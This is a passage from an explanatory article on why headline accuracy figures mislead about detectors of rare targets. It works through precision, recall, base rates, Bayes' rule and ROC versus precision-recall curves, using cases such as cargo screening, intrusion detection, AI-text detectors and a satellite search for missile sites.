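# Why Headline Accuracy Figures Mislead About Detectors of Rare Targets

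## How a detector's hits and errors are counted

A detector of rare targets searches many items for the few that matter. Its target, the thing it is built to find, may be a missile site in satellite images, a wanted person in a crowd, a tumour on a mammogram or a bomb in air cargo. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of examined items that are targets. Developers commonly build these detectors by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model using a large set of examples that people have already labelled, until the model can predict the labels of new items. The US Department of Defense (2025), in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, lists face recognition and cancer screening among the current uses of supervised learning.

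Descriptions of a detector often lead with its accuracy, which is the share of all items, both targets and non-targets, that it labels correctly. A detector with 99 percent accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms, although the figure is easily misread to mean that 99 alarms in 100 are real. Someone deciding whether to rely on an alarm, or on the absence of one, therefore needs more information than the accuracy figure.

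### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A detector gives each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the item looks more like a target. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm for any item that scores above it. In *SECURE-AI*, for example, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied a program that picks out coughs in sound recordings and raises an alarm at any score above 0.7.

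There are four possible outcomes, because an item either is or is not a target and either does or does not raise an alarm. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) explains them with an invented air-cargo screener that looks for explosives. Testers run 10,100 items through it, knowing which 100 contain a threat, and compare its output with the truth. In use, staff open every item that raises an alarm, and everything else goes onto the aircraft unopened.

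| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat inside | 90 true alarms | 10 misses | 100 |
| No threat inside | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correct silences | 10,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

Statisticians call a table like this a confusion matrix. The usual measures of a detector are all fractions calculated from the table's entries, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

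| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all items with a correct label | 9,590 / 10,100 | 0.95 | fraction correct |
| Recall | share of targets that raise an alarm | 90 / 100 | 0.90 | sensitivity, hit rate, probability of detection |
| False-positive rate | share of non-targets that raise an alarm | 500 / 10,000 | 0.05 | fall-out, probability of false alarm |
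| Precision | share of alarms that are real targets | 90 / 590 | 0.15 | positive predictive value |
| Correct share of silences | share of silent items that are not targets | 9,500 / 9,510 | 0.999 | negative predictive value |

Confusingly, engineers say "probability of detection" and doctors say "sensitivity" for the same number. Medical papers tend to replace the false-positive rate with specificity, the share of non-targets that don't trigger an alarm. Specificity and the false-positive rate always add up to one, so the cargo screener, with a false-positive rate of 0.05, has a specificity of 0.95.

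### The developer's view and the operator's view

Readers most often need to distinguish recall from precision. Recall divides the 90 true alarms by the 100 threats, while precision divides them by all 590 alarms. The same screener therefore has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.15.

Cazares ties this difference to the position of the person asking. Developers know what is in each box, and they want to know what share of the dangerous boxes and what share of the harmless ones raise an alarm. Recall and the false-positive rate measure those shares. The screener looks good on both, since it catches nine threats in ten and stops one harmless box in twenty.

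The operator beside the conveyor belt does not have this knowledge. The operator knows only whether the alarm has sounded, and wants to know how likely an alarm is to be real. Precision measures that likelihood, and it is low here because more than five in six alarms are false.

The two descriptions are consistent, so a developer who reports the first pair of numbers and an operator who complains about false alarms are both right. Five percent of 10,000 harmless boxes is 500 false alarms, while 90 percent of 100 dangerous boxes is only 90 correct alarms. False alarms outnumber correct ones because the base rate is low. A short formula gives the precision for any base rate.

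Of the screener's silences, 99.9 percent are correct, but 99.0 percent of the boxes were already harmless before any screening. A silence lowers the chance of a threat from 1 in 101 to 1 in 951, roughly a ninefold drop. An alarm raises it from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 7, a fifteenfold rise. Measured by how much it changes the chance of a threat, an alarm is at least as informative as a silence, even though only 15 percent of alarms are correct.

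For this reason Cazares advises programme managers not to reject a screener for low precision alone if its recall and false-positive rate are excellent, because a second, more expensive system can check the alarms. She also wants contracts to set requirements for the operator's measures as well as for recall and the false-positive rate, which are the developer's. Missing ten bombs in a hundred may be an acceptable risk in one setting and not in another, so she leaves the required levels to whoever weighs the consequences.

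### The detector that never raises an alarm

Suppose the airport unplugs the screener and loads every box. This amounts to labeling every box harmless, which is right for the 10,000 harmless boxes and wrong for the 100 dangerous ones. The accuracy is 10,000 / 10,100, or 99 percent, four points higher than the machine's, but the recall is zero because no dangerous box is caught.

A detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of one minus the base rate, so its accuracy rises as the target becomes rarer. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that at a base rate of 1 percent, a model can reach 99 percent accuracy without detecting a single target.

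People have known about the problem since the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting in 1884. He had made 2,803 forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6 percent of them were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time. Finley's forecasts contained 28 true alarms, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct silences. His recall was therefore 0.55 and his precision 0.28, which may have been respectable for 1884 but is much less impressive than 96.6 percent accuracy.

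Finley's data have a second weakness, which he acknowledged. The four counts require knowing the truth about every item, but his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, and some of the apparently correct forecasts of no tornado may have been misses.

The same pattern appears in current work by Solkhan and colleagues, who ran their cough detector on 2,000 short recordings of everyday sounds, 40 of which were coughs. Its accuracy was 97.2 percent, and they note that a program that never reported a cough would have scored 98 percent. The detector found 32 of the 40 coughs and raised 48 false alarms, so its precision was 40 percent.

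Compared with a detector that never raises an alarm, a working detector gains one correct label for each true alarm and loses one for each false alarm. It is therefore more accurate only if more than half of its alarms are real. The cargo screener, Finley and the cough detector all fail to meet this condition.

A detector can be useful even when it is less accurate than one that never raises an alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening in which readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary reading, at a specificity of 98.5 percent. That specificity implies about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women. A programme that called nobody back would avoid those false alarms and miss the 6.4 cancers, so it would make fewer errors and have the higher accuracy while finding no cancers.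 Accuracy gives this absurd ranking because it counts a missed tumour and an unnecessary second appointment as equal errors.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), which adopts an international specification word for word, tells evaluators not to compare models by accuracy unless targets and non-targets are reasonably balanced in number. It also recommends checking the score of a trivial rule, such as always predicting the more common class, to help interpret the models' scores. The Department of Defense guidebook lists accuracy, precision and recall among the common measures and says the choice depends on the mission and the environment.

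One way to fix this is to score targets and non-targets separately and average the two results, which gives balanced accuracy. The philosopher C. S. Peirce published a similar idea in the Finley debate. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction of the forecasts and a random guesser the rest, and he asked what fraction would reproduce the observed counts. In modern terms, that fraction is recall minus the false-positive rate. Murphy gives 0.523 for Finley. The cargo screener scores 0.85 and the unplugged one scores zero, as it should. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity rescaled, so the screener scores 0.925 and the unplugged one 0.5.

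So balanced accuracy identifies a detector that does nothing, but it doesn't help the operator much, because a screener with a balanced accuracy of 0.925 still raises 500 false alarms for 90 true ones. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for finding early oesophageal cancer, makes the same objection that even a low false-positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when nearly every patient is healthy.

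### Moving the threshold

All of these figures describe a detector at one threshold, and they change when the threshold moves. If the airport raises the threshold, false alarms might fall from 500 to 250 and threats found from 90 to 80. Precision then rises from 0.15 to 0.24, the false-positive rate halves, and accuracy climbs from 95 to 97 percent, but the number of threats that reach the aircraft doubles from 10 to 20. If the airport keeps raising the threshold until no box can exceed it, the screener becomes the detector that never raises an alarm. If the airport instead lowers the threshold until every box sets off an alarm, recall is perfect and precision equals the base rate of 1 percent.

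Those numbers are made up for illustration, but Solkhan and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on a second, noisier set of 12,161 recordings, where coughs were fairly common. They rescaled the detector's scores and chose a new threshold, which together made the detector stricter. Precision rose from 50.6 to 59.9 percent and accuracy from 78 to 83 percent, but recall fell from 82.8 to 70.2 percent. The detector missed 805 coughs, up from about 465 before the changes.

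Whoever sets the threshold chooses between kinds of error, and the people affected may want a different choice. British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face-search software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the order ended the following month. The news site DESIblitz, citing The Guardian, reports that the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Those figures count all potential matches, correct or not, so they don't show how many of the lost leads were good.

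Breast screening offers a broader comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* collects studies in which AI changed the number of women called back for further tests, and the changes point in different directions: a fall of 20 percent in a Danish programme, a rise of 13 percent in a Spanish one. The review attributes the difference to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements between readers, and not to the algorithm. (Screening programmes call the share of women called back the "recall rate", which has nothing to do with recall as defined above.)

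Recall and the false-positive rate are therefore meaningful together only if they come from the same threshold. Cazares warns against considering either without the other. If a brochure pairs the recall of a lenient setting with the false-positive rate of a strict one, no single setting of the detector achieves both.

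## Why most alarms can be false when the test score is high

Once recall and the false-positive rate come from the same threshold, one more number, the base rate, settles the precision. Of all the items a detector examines, the share that are targets and raise an alarm is recall times the base rate. The share that are harmless and raise an alarm is the false-positive rate times one minus the base rate. Precision is the real alarms divided by all the alarms:

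precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms, and it converts the developer's measures into the operator's.

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of targets for each non-target. Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (recall / false-positive rate)

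For the cargo screener, recall divided by the false-positive rate is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. An alarm therefore turns odds of 1 to 100 into 18 to 100, which is a precision of 18 / 118, the same 15 percent as before. The multiplier of 18 describes the screener at its current threshold, and the starting odds come from how often the airport's cargo contains a target.

### One detector at four base rates

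Suppose a detector with a recall of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and so a multiplier of 99, examines a million items.

| Base rate | Targets | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 | about 10,000 | about 0.01% | 99% |

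As targets become rarer, false alarms level off near 10,000 because almost every item is already harmless, but true alarms keep falling with the number of targets. Once targets are rare, making them ten times rarer cuts precision roughly tenfold.

Most people guess these figures badly. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), poses the 1-in-10,000 case as a puzzle about a medical test and admits that the answer surprised him too. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. The same effect appeared in 2017, when Welsh police scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software flagged 2,470 people and was wrong about 2,297 of them. Its precision was 7 percent, even though it wrongly flagged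 only about 1.4 percent of the crowd.

The odds form also shows how good a detector has to be. Half the alarms are real when the odds after an alarm are even, which requires:

false-positive rate = recall × odds before the alarm

When a target is rare, its odds nearly equal its base rate, so for half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. With 99 percent recall, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 allows one false alarm per 10,100 harmless items, and a base rate of 1 in a million allows one per 1.01 million. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the false-positive rate has to be one-ninth as high. Raising recall from 99 to 100 percent improves the odds that an alarm is real by only about 1 percent, whereas a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate improves them tenfold.

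### The argument against headline accuracy

The case against relying on a headline accuracy figure can now be set out in steps.

1. Someone who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, which is its precision.
2. For a given recall and false-positive rate, precision depends on the base rate in the place of use.
3. Accuracy does not fix precision. The detector in the table is 99 percent accurate at every base rate, while its precision runs from 99 percent down to 0.01 percent.
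4. Targets are usually much rarer in use than in the test.
5. So a high test accuracy gives no assurance that most alarms in use will be real.

The relationship between precision, the base rate and accuracy is arithmetic, so a critic has to argue either that targets are not so rare in use or that precision is not what matters. In some settings the critic is right. The conclusion is only that nobody can tell from the accuracy figure whether the detector is bad or whether most of its alarms are false.

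### Test sets with equal numbers of targets and non-targets

Testers often use as many targets as non-targets because targets are scarce. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a test would need ten million items to include 1,000 targets. Equal numbers also expose a detector that never raises an alarm, because it scores only 50 percent. *The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers* exposes such a detector on heavily skewed test data by reporting balanced accuracy.

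But a test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets understates the share of alarms that will be false in use. On 1,000 of each, the 99 percent detector raises 990 true alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision is 99 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision is about 1 percent, so even a tester who reports precision as well as accuracy gives the operator a figure about 100 times too high. If the developer then cuts the false-positive rate tenfold, the improvement that matters most to the operator, precision in use rises from 1 to 9 percent, but accuracy in the balanced test rises only from 99.0 to about 99.5 percent.

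A balanced sample can make alarms look much more reliable than they would be if the target were rare. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers judged up to 100 essays each, half of which a commercial detector had attributed to AI. When the officers leaned towards "AI", the detector agreed 67.8 percent of the time. If one essay in 20 were AI-written instead of one in two, the same skill would give a figure of about 10 percent.

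A balanced test is still useful because it can measure recall and the false-positive rate. The tester can then use Bayes' rule to combine these with the expected base rate and estimate precision in use. A similar correction exists for the detector's confidence scores. It is a mistake to assume that the test's accuracy or precision will be the same in use.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

Researchers often report a curve that covers every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. A detector that guesses at random traces the diagonal, and a perfect one reaches the top left corner. The area under the curve is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Random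 guessing gives a precision equal to the base rate, so the baseline of this curve drops as targets get rarer.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC curves mislead when targets are rare. They simulated a detector on 1,000 targets, first with 1,000 non-targets and then with 10,000. At a threshold that caught half the targets, false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600, so precision fell from about 75 to about 25 percent. The ROC curve was the same in both cases. They then tested programs that search a worm's genome for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes, with 111 targets among 13,555 candidates. A program called RNAmicro had a respectable ROC area of 0.886 but a precision-recall area of only 0.054.

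Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that this stability is a virtue because the ROC curve describes the detector itself, while a precision-recall curve also depends on the base rate in a particular dataset. In their simulation, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with nine non-targets per target and 0.39 with 99. For people who care mainly about the highest-scoring items, they suggest measuring the ROC area only up to some maximum false-positive rate, such as 10 percent. That limit is far too high for very rare targets. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it allows about 1,000 false alarms for every target present.

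McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compared the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves. The ROC area is one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each target's score in turn. The precision-recall area is calculated almost the same way, but each false-positive rate is divided by the share of all items that raise an alarm at that threshold. This share is small at strict thresholds, so the precision-recall area gives extra weight to harmless items that outscore the best-scoring targets, while the ROC area gives equal weight to every pair in which a harmless item outscores a target. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the areas should depend on the consequences of errors, not on how rare the target is. They prefer the ROC area for early cancer screening, where a miss has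 serious consequences, and the precision-recall area for picking molecules to send to expensive laboratory tests. They also prove that, under certain conditions, tuning a model for precision-recall area favours groups in which targets are more common.

Many papers claim the opposite, that the precision-recall area is better than the ROC area for rare targets. McDermott and colleagues found 424 of them, 167 of which gave no citation for the claim. Advice still varies. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the precision-recall curve often more informative for skewed data. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for its purpose and maximises recall while capping the share of alarms that are false.

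The choice between ROC area and precision-recall area can change which detector scores higher. In the worm-genome test, RNAmicro had a higher ROC area than MiRFinder, 0.886 to 0.772, but a lower precision-recall area, 0.054 to 0.106. Presumably MiRFinder put more real genes near the top of its list but ranked the rest of them lower than RNAmicro did.

McDermott and colleagues have the stronger argument about the areas under the two curves. But an operator works at one threshold and has little use for an average over all of them. The operator needs the precision and recall at that threshold, at the base rate where the detector will be used. A precision-recall curve gives these only if the test set has that base rate, and a curve from a balanced test set is as misleading as the accuracy figure. An ROC curve gives them after one step of arithmetic with the base rate, but readers seldom do it.

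### Computer intrusions

Axelsson applied the argument to programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Even with perfect recall, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70 percent at the same false-positive rate, precision only falls to 58 percent.

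He also considered a limit of 100 false alarms a day, which sounds practical. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the installation has 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 meets the limit. With at most two real alarms a day and about 100 false ones, precision is at most about 2 percent.

Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement of 70 percent recall at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, and he estimated that between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. The best system in a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the requirement, as did some programs that monitored requests to the operating system, so the task was not hopeless even though intrusions were rare. Accuracy figures would have hidden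 the gap between these systems and the others, because all of them were right about nearly every event. Axelsson assumed the rate of two intrusions a day, and the test results are more than 25 years old, so only the method carries over to current systems.

### AI-written text

Programs that claim to recognise AI-written text are a harder test of the argument, because such text is no longer always rare. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) cites a claim by Turnitin, whose software many universities use, that its false-positive rate is below 1 percent per document. Washington State University cancelled its AI-detection contract in February 2026. In a memo explaining the decision, described in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), the university noted that the detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term and that a 1 percent false-positive rate would mean almost 1,500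 false flags.

That estimate treats all the assignments as honest work, so it gives no precision, which depends on how many students used AI. Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, reports Turnitin's finding that 10 percent of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80 percent AI-written. That figure comes from the detector itself and includes its errors. Suppose that 10 percent of 150,000 assignments are AI-written and that the detector catches 90 percent of them. It then raises 13,500 correct flags and 1,350 false ones, a precision of 91 percent. If only 1 percent are AI-written, the number of false flags barely changes, rising to 1,485, but correct flags fall to 1,350, so most accusations are wrong.

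Isley and colleagues ran two commercial detectors on applications to an American master's programme, including essays from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have helped. GPTZero, at its strictest setting, wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of those earlier applicants on average, and Pangram 0.3 percent. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 56 percent of applicants. If its false-positive rate has held steady, at most about one in 70 of those flagged was innocent. The base-rate argument has little force here because the detector is good and the target is common. But the false-positive rate depends on what counts as a flag. When the researchers also counted essays that Pangram labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, its false-positive rate reached 12 percent of applicants in one year.

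Other detectors are much worse. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested freely available detectors on Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT. Fakespot flagged 25.5 percent of them and TMR flagged 81.4 percent. If 5 percent of submissions were AI-written, 93 percent of Fakespot's flags and 97 percent of TMR's would be false. TMR flagged a smaller share of AI-written passages than of human ones, so its multiplier is below one and a flag makes AI authorship less likely. Most of its flags would therefore be false even if half the submissions were AI-written.

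Records of actual accusations are harder to interpret. WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* reports that Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. A deputy vice-chancellor said that the figures were substantially overstated and that the university had dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigation. Bergin (2025) reported that many of the accused had done nothing wrong. Token Runner reports that a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards at Washington State between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the detector was the only evidence. Neither fraction measures the share of flags that were false, since a board may clear a guilty student for lack of proof or punish an innocent one.

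### Are recall and the false-positive rate enough?

Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate, so one test can serve many places of use. Richardson and colleagues' defence of the ROC curve rests on the same property. That is a good reason to measure the two rates, but a report that gives only them doesn't tell the operator how likely an alarm is to be real. A false-positive rate of 1 percent is excellent at a base rate of 1 in 2 and hopeless at 1 in a million, so somebody has to supply the base rate. Cazares advises programme managers to estimate it early, from historical records or intelligence tips, and notes that it can vary with time and place.

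### Do the rates stay fixed?

The opposite objection is that the two rates do change with the base rate, because the mix of easy and hard cases changes too. Doctors usually test people with symptoms, as Scientific American points out, and this raises the base rate. The healthy people in that group also have symptoms, so they may be harder to tell from the sick than healthy people in general.

In Saito and Rehmsmeier's data, MiRFinder had an ROC area of 0.992 when the non-targets were scrambled versions of real genes. The area fell to 0.772 on the worm genome, where the non-targets were natural sequences that another program had picked out as plausible candidates. The base rate also fell, from about 7 percent to under 1 percent, but a lower base rate cannot by itself move an ROC curve, so the drop in area came from the different items. Axelsson suspected a similar weakness in the DARPA test,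 which varied the attacks but apparently not the harmless background traffic, and so may have understated false alarms.

Text detectors vary in the same way. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found false-positive rates from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent across detectors run on the same human-written academic papers. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, Fakespot's false-positive rate rose from 25.5 to 87.6 percent, while TMR's fell from 81.4 to 14.2 percent. Error rates can also depend on the writer. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers, but warns that the result may not hold for current systems. Isley and colleagues found no such gap between international and domestic applicants. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues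 that some unevenness is unavoidable, because a detector with no information about a student's usual style will flag students whose prose happens to resemble AI output.

Bayes' rule is exact when it uses the recall and false-positive rate the detector has in use, but its result can be wrong if those rates come from a test with a different mix of items. Headline accuracy is still misleading despite this problem. The error doesn't always favour the developer. A search for missile sites across a whole region covers empty desert that few detectors would mistake for a launcher, so the false-positive rate may be lower than in a test full of lookalikes.

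### When low precision is acceptable

Low precision is no defect if checking an alarm is cheap and missing a target is costly. Most fire alarms are false, Scientific American observes, and people accept the nuisance because the rare real one saves lives. The trade-off has a simple form. If a check reliably finds the target, checking an alarm is worthwhile when

precision > cost of a check / cost of a miss

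At a precision of 1 percent, checking every alarm is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a check. For the cargo screener, at 15 percent, a miss has to be about seven times as bad as opening a box, and a bomb on an aircraft is far worse than that. When the difference is smaller, neither checking every alarm nor ignoring them all works. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that the first wastes effort and the second makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

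The defence assumes that the burden of a check includes all the harm a false alarm does, including harm to people outside the organisation that runs the detector. Opening a misconduct case may take a university little effort but can seriously harm the student. WDEF describes investigations at Australian Catholic University that lasted six months and left transcripts marked "results withheld", which could block job applications. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes the emotional harm.

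It also assumes that a check can show whether an alarm was correct. Airport staff can open a box to see whether it holds a bomb, but an investigator who rereads a flagged essay is only guessing again from the same text. Confirming the alarm takes independent evidence, such as drafts, notes or an interview, which is why Garland argues that detection scores should never be the sole evidence of misconduct.

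## Searching a whole region instead of sorting a set of pictures

Cargo boxes and student essays are separate items, so a tester can count the harmless ones that raised no alarm. A satellite image of a province has no such natural units. Cazares distinguishes threat classification, in which a system sorts a fixed set of items, from threat detection, in which it first has to find the items in a continuous stream of data. Her example of detection is a system that travels ahead of a convoy and looks for bombs buried in the road. Testers can count its hits, misses and false alarms, but not the bomb-free places where it correctly raised no alarm, because a road has no set number of places.

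A tester could cut the road into sections, and Cazares asks whether they should be ten metres, one metre or one centimetre long. Suppose the system covers 10 kilometres and raises 20 false alarms. With ten-metre sections, there are 1,000 items and the false-positive rate is about 2 percent. The rate falls to 0.2 percent with one-metre sections and 0.002 percent with one-centimetre sections. Accuracy rises from about 98 percent to 99.998 percent, although the system has done the same thing and raised two false alarms per kilometre in every case.

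For imagery the matching measure is false alarms per square kilometre. Recall and precision also still work, because neither uses the correct silences. The density of targets takes over the role of the base rate:

precision = (recall × targets per km²) / (recall × targets per km² + false alarms per km²)

A search also needs a rule for deciding when an alarm has hit a target, since the position a detector reports seldom matches the target's recorded position exactly. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, lists several rules, including one that accepts any alarm within a set distance of the recorded position. A larger distance turns some false alarms into hits, so two searches are comparable only if they use similar rules.

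### The search for missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of this kind in enough detail to follow it from the training pictures to the final list. The researchers, at the University of Missouri, looked for launch sites along the coast of south-east China, near Taiwan. A site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post. The study area had about 94,000 square kilometres of land. The detector searched 88,643 of these and left out the rest because the images were too coarse. Fourteen of the 16 known sites in the study area came from a public list, and student analysts discovered the other two during the study.

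The team trained a neural network on 94 sites elsewhere in China. For each site they added four pictures of land without a site, taken 5 kilometres to the north, south, east and west so that the surroundings would look similar. They mirrored, rotated and shifted every picture, which turned 94 pictures of sites into 893,376. The network learns from the copies to recognise a site at any angle, but they all show the same 94 sites.

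They tested the network with cross-validation. They split the original pictures into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 98.2 percent.

For the search, the team cut the imagery into about 66,000 tiles, each 1,280 metres on a side. A window 256 metres wide moved across each tile in steps of 64 metres, which gives 289 windows per tile and 19.7 million in all. Because the windows overlap so much, a site at the edge of one window lies near the middle of another. The network scored every window, and 9,278 passed a threshold of 0.99.

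A single site or lookalike can trigger detections in several neighbouring windows, so a clustering program merged nearby detections and ranked the resulting 2,079 candidates by their combined scores. It also discarded detections with no neighbours as probable noise. One discarded detection was a real missile site, which the network had scored at 0.99999 in one window but missed in all the surrounding ones. People then reviewed the remaining candidates on screen.

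### A better network and 338 false alarms

Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, searched the same region with a newer type of network. They trained it on 101 sites and 404 pictures of nearby areas without a site. In cross-validation it missed one site and raised one false alarm, giving a recall of 99.0 percent, a false-positive rate of 0.25 percent and a balanced accuracy of 99.4 percent.

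In the search, the detector produced 354 candidates after clustering, and 16 of them were real. The list included all the known sites, but precision was only 4.5 percent. The density formula gives the same precision, using 0.18 sites and 3.8 false alarms per 1,000 square kilometres. For half the candidates to be real, false alarms would have had to be as rare as the sites, about one per 5,500 square kilometres.

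The team next checked each candidate for the parts that a missile site should have. They trained more networks to find launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of those vehicles, ran them on sharper images of the 354 candidates, and combined the results. One combination kept all 16 sites and cut the false alarms to 39. Another cut them to 11 but missed one site.

| Stage | Real sites | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 km² |
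|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network, after clustering | 15 | about 2,060 | 0.7% | 23 |
| 2020 network, after clustering | 16 | 338 | 4.5% | 3.8 |
| With parts check, no site lost | 16 | 39 | 29% | 0.44 |
| With parts check, one site lost | 15 | 11 | 58% | 0.12 |

The last two rows probably overstate performance somewhat. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of parts, measures and methods, and these two scored best in the same region used to test them. With only 16 sites to find, some combinations will do well by luck, and others might do best in a new region.

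The first two rows show how little the test revealed about the search. The old network had a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent in cross-validation and the new one 0.25 percent, which is hardly a difference, yet the new one gave about six times fewer false alarms over the same land. (The two searches also used different thresholds and clustering distances, so the network may not deserve all the credit.)

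Rates per square kilometre depend on which area is counted. The 2020 paper reports 3.08 errors per 1,000 square kilometres, while the table above gives 3.8. The lower figure comes from dividing by the full study area of 109,724 square kilometres, which includes the sea. Nobody searched the sea for missile sites, so the smaller area used in the table, which excludes it, is the right one.

### What the test predicted for the search

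At a false-positive rate of 0.25 percent, 19.7 million windows would produce about 49,000 false detections before clustering. Cannaday and colleagues report 2,079 detections of any kind, about one twenty-fourth as many. In this respect, the headline figure made the detector look worse than it was.

The count of 2,079 may be a copying error, however, because it is also exactly the number of clusters in the 2017 study. The same table in the 2020 paper lists 93,000 raw detections for the old network, but the original paper gives 9,278, which matches the sum of its counts for the ten parts of the study area. The larger figure may contain an extra digit by mistake, or it may come from a recount at the lower threshold of 0.9 used in 2020. The 2020 paper uses it to say that the new network had about 44 times fewer detections, but with the original figure the factor is 4.5.

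The 2017 figures support the same conclusion without relying on the doubtful numbers. At a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent, the network should have made about 59,000 false detections, but it made only 9,278 detections in total. Marcum and colleagues give a higher false-positive rate, 1.6 percent, for the threshold of 0.99 that they used in the search, which would mean 315,000 false detections. But a stricter threshold cannot add false detections, so the 1.6 percent presumably includes pictures that the network correctly labelled as empty with less than 99 percent confidence.

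Part of the gap between prediction and search comes from the threshold, since the 0.3 percent applies to a threshold of 0.5. The choice of test pictures probably explains much of the rest. The team chose land 5 kilometres from missile sites because it tends to have the same kind of terrain, roads and buildings as the sites. An ordinary stretch of the province includes a lot of forest, hillside and farmland that looks nothing like a launch site.

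A test can also underestimate false alarms. A few hundred pictures of empty land will leave out many of the odd structures in 90,000 square kilometres, and a detector may respond to all of them. False alarm rates also vary from place to place. In the 2017 search, the ten parts of the study area had between about 9 and 62 candidates per 1,000 square kilometres, almost all of them false. A rate per square kilometre therefore still depends on which land the images show, even though it doesn't depend on how they are divided.

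### The estimate of 88,000 errors

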